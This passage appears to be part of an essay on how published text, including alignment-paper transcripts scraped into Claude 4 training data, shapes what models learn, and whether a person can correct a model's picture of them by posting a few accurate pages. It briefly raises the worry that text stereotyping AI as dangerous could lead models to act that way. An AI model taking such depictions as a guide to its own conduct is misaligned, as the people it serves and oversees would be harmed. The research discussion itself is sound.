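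Text that alignment researchers publish does reach training data. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, reports that about 250,000 transcripts from an alignment paper entered the training data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models after someone scraped them from the public web. This worries him, partly because text that stereotypes AI systems as dangerous might make them behave that way. A researcher who shares his worry might block the software that collects web pages for training. But if Halvard blocked it from her site, the models would have only other people's accounts of her.

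None of this is proven to work for a real person. The experiments that support it used invented biographies, short books and large numbers of generated documents, and a researcher who writes five versions of a sentence isn't adding hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a hundred news articles repeat the distortion, five accurate pages may make no difference to what a model learns. The advice probably helps people with few mentions online most, because five pages could be a large share of the total. Following it also takes only an afternoon, and a chatbot with a search tool could find the statement long before a new model is trained on it.
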